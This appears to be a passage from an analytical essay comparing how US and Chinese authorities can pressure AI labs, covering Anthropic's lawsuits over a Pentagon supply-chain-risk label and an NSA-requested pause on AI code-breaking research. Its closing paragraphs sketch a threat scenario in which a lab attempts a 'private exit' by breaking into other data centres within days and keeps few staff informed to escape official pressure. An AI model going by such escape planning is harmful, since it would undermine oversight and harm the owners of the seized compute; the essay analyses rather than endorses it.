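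A Chinese company in this position would have had almost nowhere to go. Anthropic went to two courts on March 9, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, and the courts disagreed:

- In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo that it wrote after taking two of the three measures in dispute, and the threat to use the Defense Production Act had treated Anthropic as essential to national security days before officials called it a danger.
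- In Washington, an appeals court upheld the label under the other law on September 25, by two votes to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon had acted reasonably, because a model with too many restrictions might shut down in the middle of a military operation.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the Washington case, and the request was still pending in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling leaves American companies open to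 punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

The courts gave Anthropic less protection than its victory in San Francisco suggests. Lin's ruling there came six months after the ban. In April the Washington court had refused to suspend a second label while it considered the case, describing the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one company's finances. After Lin ruled against the Pentagon, one of its senior officials said Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The official may have been right in law, since the second label did not depend on Lin's decision and could still keep Anthropic from winning military customers.

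### A pause on code-breaking research

The NSA's dealings with the labs over cryptography look more like Chinese practice. In December 2026, newspapers reported that the agency had asked American labs to pause research on using AI to find weaknesses in encryption. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had done so. Google's work nearly stopped in November, and Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei is less certain that every lab complied. If Reuters' sources are right, three leading AI companies paused a line of research for weeks at a security agency's request, without a published order and before the public knew.

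In their careful public reply of December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced no pause. They said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to them and consulted officials on what to disclose. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making the same discoveries. They were politely disagreeing with a request that they had apparently followed in private. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more accommodating, and told a podcast that the government was right to decide how such sensitive work is done and who sees the results.

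Geo News reports that the NSA is considering stricter rules, including security clearances for people who do this research and a first look at any significant finding. It is unclear whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The security expert Christopher Soghoian expects the effort to fail because foreign companies would do the research instead. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. A Chinese lab might therefore reach an ability like the Hangzhou lab's while its American rivals were paused.

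### Powers or recourse

The Chinese and American governments can both take away a lab's customers, restrict its chips and make requests it would be unwise to refuse. The American threat went further in one respect than anything in the Chinese cases, because Hegseth proposed to force a company to supply its model on the government's terms. Chinese officials have clear authority to compel production only after a defence mobilisation. The Pentagon never carried out its threat, so no court has ruled on whether the Defense Production Act allows such an order.

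The Chinese state has much greater power over people than the US government does. It can detain them without trial, restrict their families' travel and legally require them to inform. Anthropic's dispute involved nothing similar. Its executives publicly refused a demand from the defence secretary, and no source suggests they risked arrest or needed permission to travel.

For a company that only wants to refuse the state, the larger difference is recourse. Alibaba waived its right to a hearing, and the law gave the parties to the Manus sale no way to appeal. Anthropic argued its case in court and in the press, won part of it and kept its two restrictions. A Chinese founder who refused the Ministry of State Security on similar grounds would have to complain to officials who answer to the same Party body as the ministry.

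But legal recourse would do little for a lab in either country that attempted a private exit. The attack would take days, too little time for a lawsuit that takes months, and no American judge would allow a company to break into other people's data centres. Federal agents could raid a building in San Francisco about as fast as police could raid one in Hangzhou. The cryptography pause also suggests that American labs may not go to court when officials warn of a serious danger, especially if the labs share the concern.

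Recourse might matter in the months before an attempt, through its effect on staff. Employees of OpenAI and Google, signing as private individuals, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, a competitor, against their own government. Engineers in Hangzhou who took their founder's side against a security agency would risk their liberty and their families' freedom to travel. An American founder could therefore expect more people to stay loyal under official pressure, while a Chinese founder would have to involve so few people that officials never learned whom to pressure.
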